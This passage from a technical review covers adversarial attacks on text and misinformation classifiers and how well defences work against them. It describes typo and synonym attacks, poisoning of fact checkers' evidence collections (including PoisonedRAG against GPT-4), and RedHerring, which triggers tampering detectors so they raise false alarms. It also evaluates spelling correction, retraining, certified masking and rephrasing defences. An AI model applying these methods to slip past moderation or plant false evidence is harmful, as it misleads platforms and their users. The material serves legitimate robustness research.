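A model that would correct "%harming" to "charming" when asked can still label a review containing it negative, because a prompt that asks only for a label doesn't require the model to produce the corrected word first. The edit may weaken the evidence for "charming" and add some for "harming", which has nearly the opposite sentiment. In a short review, that can be enough to change the label.

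Better spelling ability does not help a model withstand synonym substitutions. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) makes the related point that two edits can change a model's output in similar ways while disrupting different parts of its internal processing. A model that is robust to one kind of edit may therefore remain vulnerable to the other.

Reasoning before answering could help with misspellings. If the model first generates the corrected sentence, the rest of its answer can draw on the correct spelling. Reasoning would also make Charmer harder to use, because that attack relies on the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" immediately after the prompt. Those probabilities would instead depend on the reasoning text, which can vary from one run to the next. The attacker would have to run the model several times to measure the effect of each edit, and each run would take longer.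 Attacks such as SEP-Attack would be less affected, since they use only the final label.

None of the experiments described here compares the same sentiment or misinformation classifier with and without reasoning. There is also some reason to expect reasoning to do harm, since typos hurt language models more in mathematical problems than in classification, perhaps because a mistake in an early step carries through to the answer. But this is weak evidence about sentiment, because one unreadable number can make a mathematical problem unsolvable, while a review usually contains other clues.

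### Misleading a fact checker through its evidence

Some fact checkers search a collection of documents for evidence before they judge a claim, and an attacker can mislead them by adding false documents, without editing the claim. In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026) used a language model to write five fluent but misleading sentences for each training claim in two datasets. These sentences made up only 3.1% and 7.4% of the two collections, but as much as 35.2% of the retrieved evidence. In the worst case, the F1 score fell by 46.9%, from an already low 0.28 to 0.15, though this figure comes from a single run. On the other dataset, the largest fall was 15.2%. The researchers added false sentences only to the evidence used in training, so the experiment shows how bad evidence can affect what a fact checker learns, not what happens when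 someone plants false documents after training. The fact checker was also a relative of BERT, not a large language model. For large models, Qazi and colleagues cite an earlier attack, PoisonedRAG, which planted five false passages per question and got GPT-4 to give the attacker's chosen answer 90–99% of the time.

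## Defences: spelling correction, retraining, guarantees and detection

A platform can try to undo an attacker's edits before classifying the text. Li and colleagues tested this by running TextBugger's output through Microsoft's spelling checker, which takes the surrounding words into account, and then giving the corrected texts to the classifiers. The table shows the share of labels flipped.

| Classifier | IMDB: before correction | IMDB: after | Rotten Tomatoes: before | Rotten Tomatoes: after |
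|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 100% | 20.8% | 95.7% | 31.1% |
| Microsoft Azure | 100% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 30.8% |
| IBM Watson | 97.1% | 27.1% | 98.8% | 36.3% |
| fastText | 85.4% | 21.1% | 65.5% | 28.6% |
| Google Cloud | 70.1% | 22.2% | 86.9% | 38.2% |

On toxic comments, correction cut the attack's success against Perspective from 60.1% to 35.6% and against IBM's classifier from 61.8% to 14.8%.

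The spell checker corrected fewer than 10% of TextBugger's word replacements, which are mostly spelled correctly. DeepWordBug, which only misspells words, did worse than TextBugger after correction, flipping 9.8–15.9% of the labels on IMDB. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker could replace more words and misspell fewer.

An attacker might not have to plan around the spelling checker. TextBugger chose its edits before the checker was in place. If a platform built the checker into its service, any edit that the checker reversed would leave the confidence score unchanged, so TextBugger would pick a different one. The figures after correction therefore probably understate what TextBugger could do against a service that always corrects spelling.

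### A word recogniser in front of the classifier

Pruthi and colleagues let their attacker search for the most damaging typo with the spelling correction already in place. Their defence is a small neural network that predicts the intended word at each position in a sentence and passes its predictions to the classifier. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters between them, so "beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same representation. For other typos, it relies on the surrounding words and on its training in restoring deliberately misspelled film reviews.

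The recogniser has a vocabulary of 10,000 words. It can leave a word it can't identify unchanged, replace it with a neutral word such as "a", or pass it to a second recogniser with a vocabulary of 78,000 words. With the second recogniser as backup, it got 6.9% of words wrong in reviews where nearly every longer word contained a typo, compared with 11.2% for After the Deadline, a free spelling checker.

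The table shows BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences when the attacker could make one edit. Without an attack, it was 90.3%.

| Attacker's edit | With adversarial training | With the word recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two letters | 69.2% | 88.3% |
| Drop a letter | 63.6% | 81.1% |
| Add a letter | 50.0% | 78.0% |

When the attacker could choose among all the permitted kinds of edit, the recogniser raised accuracy from 45.8% to 75%.

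The most accurate recogniser isn't always the best defence because, as with tokenisers, it also matters how many different inputs the attacker can get through to the classifier. Pruthi and colleagues measure this as sensitivity, the number of different outputs from the recogniser divided by the number of misspellings tried. If 100 misspellings of a sentence lead to 40 different corrected sentences, the sensitivity is 0.4. Replacing every unknown word with "a" lowers the sensitivity but loses some information.

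These results cover only typos inside a word, and the recogniser had been trained on the same kinds of typo. The test did not include inserted spaces or homoglyphs, which did well in the 2024 contest.

### Retraining and the old examples

Adversarial training changes the classifier rather than the text. Li and colleagues added 2,000 adversarial texts generated by TextBugger, with their correct labels, to the training data for each of their own classifiers. These are the results on IMDB.

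| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered reviews: before | After retraining | TextBugger's success: before | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.1% | 83.5% | 95.2% | 28.0% |
| CNN | 89.4% | 85.3% | 90.5% | 15.7% |
| LSTM | 90.7% | 88.6% | 86.7% | 11.6% |

The LSTM seems to have become far more robust at a cost of about two points of accuracy. But Li and colleagues define success after retraining as the share of "the adversarial samples" that the new model mislabels, and they describe no new attack. The 86.7% and the 11.6% therefore answer different questions:

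- **Before retraining:** for how many reviews can TextBugger find an edit that fools this model?
- **After retraining:** how many of the existing edited reviews still fool the new model?

An attack stops as soon as the label flips, so the texts it produces usually lie just past the old model's threshold. Retraining shifts the threshold and puts many of those texts back on the correct side. A new attack would start from the original review and search for edits that flip the retrained model's label. A classifier that has learned that "terrib1e" is negative may still misclassify a review containing "terr ible".

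Old adversarial examples often fail on a different model, even without adversarial training. Before retraining, logistic regression and the CNN mislabelled only 28.8% and 23.8% of the reviews that TextBugger had altered to fool the LSTM. Much of the fall from 86.7% to 11.6% could therefore come from replacing one model with another. The retrained LSTM also mislabelled 11.4% of unaltered reviews, so it handled the old examples about as well as ordinary text. That would be unsurprising if the test used the same 2,000 texts as the training, and Li and colleagues don't say that they kept the training and test texts separate.

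Retraining looks much less effective against a fresh attack. Pruthi and colleagues found that adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy only from 64.1% to 69.2% when the attacker could swap two letters. In the 2024 contest, the strongest attacks still flipped nearly all of the retrained RoBERTa's labels in most domains. Li and colleagues themselves warn that the defender needs to know the attacker's method and have enough examples of it, while attackers can keep their methods private and change them often.

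### Guarantees from random masking

A defence that works against known attacks may fail against new ones. Some researchers therefore try to prove that no attack can change a label by altering at most a certain number of words. They call this guarantee certified robustness.

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RanMASK. It hides a random selection of words, runs the classifier on the masked text, and repeats this with many other selections. The text gets the most frequent label. The classifier also trains on masked text so that it can handle the missing words.

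For example, take a negative review of 20 words in which each vote sees only two. There are C(20,2) = 190 possible pairs of words. If an attacker changes *d* words, any pair that contains none of them looks exactly as it did before, so its vote stays the same. The share of pairs that contain at least one changed word is

1 − C(20 − d, 2) / C(20, 2)

Suppose 85% of the pairs vote "negative" on the original review. In the worst case, every pair that contains a changed word switches from negative to positive.

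| Words changed | Pairs affected | Share affected | Negative votes left, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 10.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 37 | 19.5% | 65.5% |
| 3 | 54 | 28.4% | 56.6% |
| 4 | 70 | 36.8% | 48.2% |

The prediction is guaranteed to stay "negative" if the attacker changes up to three words, whichever words they choose and whatever they replace them with. A fourth change could alter the prediction.

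This simple bound is pessimistic because some of the affected pairs already voted "positive", so changing them removes no negative votes. If 85% of the affected pairs had voted "negative", four changes could remove at most 31.3 points, leaving at least 53.7%, and the label would not change. Zeng and colleagues estimate this share from the overall vote, and *MaskPure* (2024), a related method, uses the same approximation. The approximation extends the guarantee but weakens it, because an attacker may choose words whose pairs vote "negative" more often than average.

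A computer can easily check all 190 pairs. But a 200-word review with 20 words visible has more than 10^27 possible selections, so the defender has to take a random sample. The guarantee then holds with high statistical confidence rather than with certainty.

Hiding more words strengthens the guarantee but leaves the classifier less text to work with. In *MaskPure*'s test of RanMASK on news items, accuracy was 96.2% with 40% of the words hidden, and the method could guarantee at least half of the labels against one changed word. With 90% hidden, accuracy was 91.1% and the guarantee covered five changed words. On short film-review sentences, Zeng and colleagues could guarantee more than half of the labels against only two changed words.

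Voting also makes standard attack programs less effective, which can make a model look more robust than it is. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021) explains that one replacement may not change the result of any vote, so the program detects no fall in the score and discards a word that would have helped later. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) found that a randomly masked model did best with a single masked copy of each text and became more vulnerable as the number of copies rose. It attributes most of the model's apparent robustness to misleading the attack program. This effect changes success rates measured with ordinary attacks but not the mathematical guarantee.

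### Edits outside the guarantee

RanMASK's guarantee covers a typo inside a word, which counts as one changed word. It doesn't cover an inserted space, because the proof compares the two texts position by position. If "weak" becomes "we ak", a 20-word review has 21 words and every later word shifts by one place. Rewriting whole phrases can also change more words than the guarantee allows. In *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023), MAYA, an attack that can rephrase parts of a sentence, reduced RanMASK's accuracy on news items to 19.8%.

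Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, extend guarantees to inserting, deleting and reordering words. They treat a text as a list of word vectors, so that each edit changes the vectors, their order or both. The classifier then votes on many randomly disturbed copies, with a kind of disturbance that suits the edit:

- For synonyms, it replaces words at random and favours those closest in meaning.
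- For reordering, it shuffles positions.
- For insertion, it adds random numbers to the vectors.
- For deletion, it sets some vectors to zero.

With normally distributed random numbers, the standard result says that the label can't change as long as the total change to the vectors is smaller than

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here σ is the size of the random disturbance, p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the two leading labels, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For a vote of 85% to 15%, R is about 1.04σ. R limits how far the vectors may move, and this distance is harder to interpret than a number of words.

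Text-CRS classified an average of 81.7% of texts correctly with a guarantee across its experiments. Zhang and colleagues write that their guarantee for insertion can also apply to the other word edits. That guarantee could in principle cover splitting "weak" into "we ak", but only if the fragments' vectors stay within the limit. Their experiments concern whole words, and they leave typos to spelling checkers.

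An earlier method, *SAFER* (2020), reached 87.35% guaranteed accuracy on IMDB, but only against synonyms from a table known in advance. Zeng and colleagues object that a defender won't know which synonyms an attacker uses, so RanMASK's guarantee covers any replacement word.

A guarantee that covers any word replacement has a drawback for misinformation, because replacing words can make a true sentence false. Zhou and colleagues changed "12 people were injured" to "24 people were killed" by hand, which takes two replacements. If a classifier labels the true sentence reliable and guarantees that label against any two replacements, it must label the false sentence reliable too.

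### How detectors look for tampering

A platform can look for signs of an attack and send suspicious texts to a moderator instead of trying to label altered texts correctly. *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest* (2022) describes RS&V, which makes several copies of a text with words randomly replaced by synonyms, then flags the text if the copies' majority label differs from the text's own label.

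Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, tested three other detectors:

- WDR removes each word in turn and records how the classifier's scores change. A second model, trained on attacked and ordinary texts, looks for the pattern that attacks leave behind.
- FGWS replaces rare words with common synonyms, because attacks often introduce rare words. It flags the text if the classifier's confidence falls by more than 0.05.
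- UAPAD adds a fixed disturbance to the input and flags the text if the label changes. It relies on the fact that attacked texts tend to lie close to the classifier's threshold.

Rusert first ran the detectors on equal numbers of ordinary texts and texts altered by PWWS. They correctly classified 89–94% of the news items, but only 56–84% of the Rotten Tomatoes snippets. All four datasets contained news or film reviews, so the results don't show how well the detectors would work on misinformation.

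### RedHerring: making the alarm go off

RedHerring tries to make a detector report an attack while the classifier still gives the correct label. It finds an influential word by deletion, as TextFooler does, and uses BERT to generate candidate words to insert beside it. It tries the candidates until one triggers the detector without changing the classifier's label. If none does, it keeps the most promising candidate and moves to another word.

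In this invented example, a classifier labels "The film was dull" negative. RedHerring adds "turgid" before "dull", and the classifier's confidence in the negative label is now 0.97. FGWS replaces the rare word "turgid" with a more common word, which lowers the confidence to 0.90. Because of this drop of 0.07, FGWS flags the sentence as adversarial, although the classifier's label was correct throughout.

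RedHerring lowered the detectors' accuracy by an average of 39 points for WDR, 62 for FGWS and 39 for UAPAD across four datasets. The classifiers' accuracy rose by three to eight points, because RedHerring rejects any word that would make the classifier err. FGWS flagged 685 of 1,000 texts (68.5%) in one test on news items. Rusert's table of false-positive rates gives 50.4% for that test, apparently because it lists the fall in accuracy instead.

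The term "false alarm" is debatable here, since a program has altered the text. Rusert counts the alarm as false because the classifier hasn't been fooled, and expects moderators to agree. Three people who could see both models' answers judged whether an attack was taking place. Their majority verdict matched the detector's for 41% of RedHerring's texts, 67% of PWWS's and 87% of the unaltered ones.

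The attack would be hard to carry out on a real platform because it needs confidence scores from both the classifier and the detector. Its effect also depends on how the platform combines the two. Rusert assumes that the platform may reject a post as soon as the classifier flags it, and that the detector checks only the posts that pass. A hateful post that the classifier caught would then never reach the detector, so an attacker would have to flood the platform with harmless posts to waste moderators' time.

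Retraining the detector helped little. Rusert trained WDR on RedHerring's texts and then attacked it again on Rotten Tomatoes snippets. The detector's accuracy under attack rose from 11.0% to 16.4% with RoBERTa as the classifier, from 2.8% to 11.6% with ALBERT, and from 4.0% to 12.4% with T5, a model that generates the label as text.

A simpler remedy is to ignore the detector's alarm when the classifier is very confident. With a cut-off of about 0.9, FGWS's accuracy on RedHerring's news items rose from 34.9% to 82.6%, while the share of PWWS attacks it caught fell from 96.8% to 88.9%. Rusert didn't test attackers who knew about the cut-off. Such an attacker could try to keep the classifier's confidence below 0.9 when using RedHerring, or to push its confidence in the wrong label above 0.9 when using an ordinary attack, as HotFlip did with full access to the model.

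### A 2025 design tested on rumours

Chai, Liu and colleagues introduced the ARHOCD system in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (December 2025). It uses the language model LLaMA to rephrase each post several times, classifies the original and every rephrasing, and combines the scores. This should make an attack tailored to one exact wording much less effective.

In the simplest version, the final score is the plain average over the post and its N rephrasings. If each score has variance σ² and their expected value lies a distance δ on the correct side of the threshold, then

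P(correct label) ≥ 1 − σ² / [(N + 1)δ²]

When σ and δ are both 0.2, the formula gives no guarantee for a single text, but with nine rephrasings it guarantees a 90% chance of a correct label. This holds only if the errors are independent. If LLaMA keeps the attacker's misleading word in most of its rephrasings, the classifier may mislabel them all. The formula also treats the original post's wording as typical, although the attacker chose it because it is unusual.

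Chai and colleagues tested their approach on hate speech, extremist posts and PHEME, a set of 6,425 tweets about news events, 37% of them rumours. The table shows how often altered PHEME tweets fooled BERT when it was protected by different defences. The TFAdjusted attack replaces words with synonyms, and ExplainDrive combines several kinds of edit.

| Defence | DeepWordBug | TFAdjusted | TREPAT | ExplainDrive |
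|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 58.3% | 43.6% | 75.0% |
| Adversarial training | 50.6% | 48.7% | 39.7% | 63.4% |
| Fast adversarial training (a 2025 method) | 56.3% | 57.1% | 43.6% | 72.1% |
| SAFER | 47.3% | 47.2% | 45.4% | 61.4% |
| Language model cleans up the text | 19.4% | 21.0% | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| Rephrase and average | 16.0% | 16.4% | 23.3% | 31.9% |
| Rephrase and average, five classifiers | 12.1% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 19.7% |

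The methods that use a language model did far better than retraining or random synonyms. Asking the model to clean up the text worked almost as well as averaging over rephrasings, and better against TREPAT. A language model can undo more than typos, since the clean-up cut the success of synonym-replacement attacks by nearly two thirds.

The full ARHOCD system combines five classifiers related to BERT, gives less weight to scores that vary a lot, and trains both the classifiers and the weighting on attacked texts. The three attacks used in its training fooled it 10.6% of the time, and ExplainDrive, an attack not used in its training, fooled it 13.2% of the time. Chai and colleagues gave the rival defences five classifiers as well. ExplainDrive fooled the best of these rivals 15.4% of the time. Under that attack, the rival's accuracy was 82.1% and ARHOCD's was 82.9%, a difference of five or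 six of the 643 test tweets.

Most of ARHOCD's advantage comes from using several classifiers. ExplainDrive's success rate rose to 30.7% when ARHOCD used BERT alone, but only to 14.8% when fixed weights replaced its elaborate weighting.

Chai and colleagues assume that attackers know how the detector works. But to test the full system, they describe making one altered test set per scenario and evaluating every defence on it. If so, they made no new attacks against ARHOCD itself, and its low rates have the same weakness as the 11.6% for TextBugger's retrained LSTM. An attacker who could query the complete system might find wordings that still work after the rephrasing.

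### What the defences cost

A defence has to process every post, although attackers write very few of them. The table compares the work each defence needs for a 200-word post and its known effects on ordinary texts. The figures of 100 votes and ten rephrasings are illustrative.

| Defence | Work for each post | Effect on ordinary texts |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | One classification, as before | Accuracy changed by between −4.1 and +2.6 points in Li and colleagues' tests |
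| RanMASK, 100 votes | 100 classifications | Accuracy on news items fell from 96.2% to 91.1% as masking rose from 40% to 90% |
| WDR | 201 classifications | 9–45% of unaltered texts flagged |
| FGWS | Two classifications | 8–51% flagged |
| UAPAD | Two classifications | 10–43% flagged |
| ARHOCD, ten rephrasings | Ten generated texts and 55 classifications | No figure for unaltered tweets |

Chai and colleagues consider ARHOCD practical to run. Their averages for PHEME imply that, under the three familiar attacks, ARHOCD labelled about 14% of non-rumour tweets as rumours. The attacks had altered those tweets too, so the rate for unaltered tweets is probably lower.

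The detectors' false-alarm rates follow from their accuracy on unaltered texts in Rusert's experiments. Even the lowest rate would be a problem on a large platform. Suppose 100 of 100,000 posts come from an attack program, and a detector catches 90 of them but also flags 8% of the rest. Moderators would receive 8,082 posts, and only about one in 90 would be an attack. If the platform blocked flagged posts automatically, it would wrongly block 7,992 posts.

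Limiting queries stopped BERT-Attack on news articles. It requires no extra classification and does not change the labels of ordinary posts, but it offers no protection against a text that an attacker has already perfected on a similar model.
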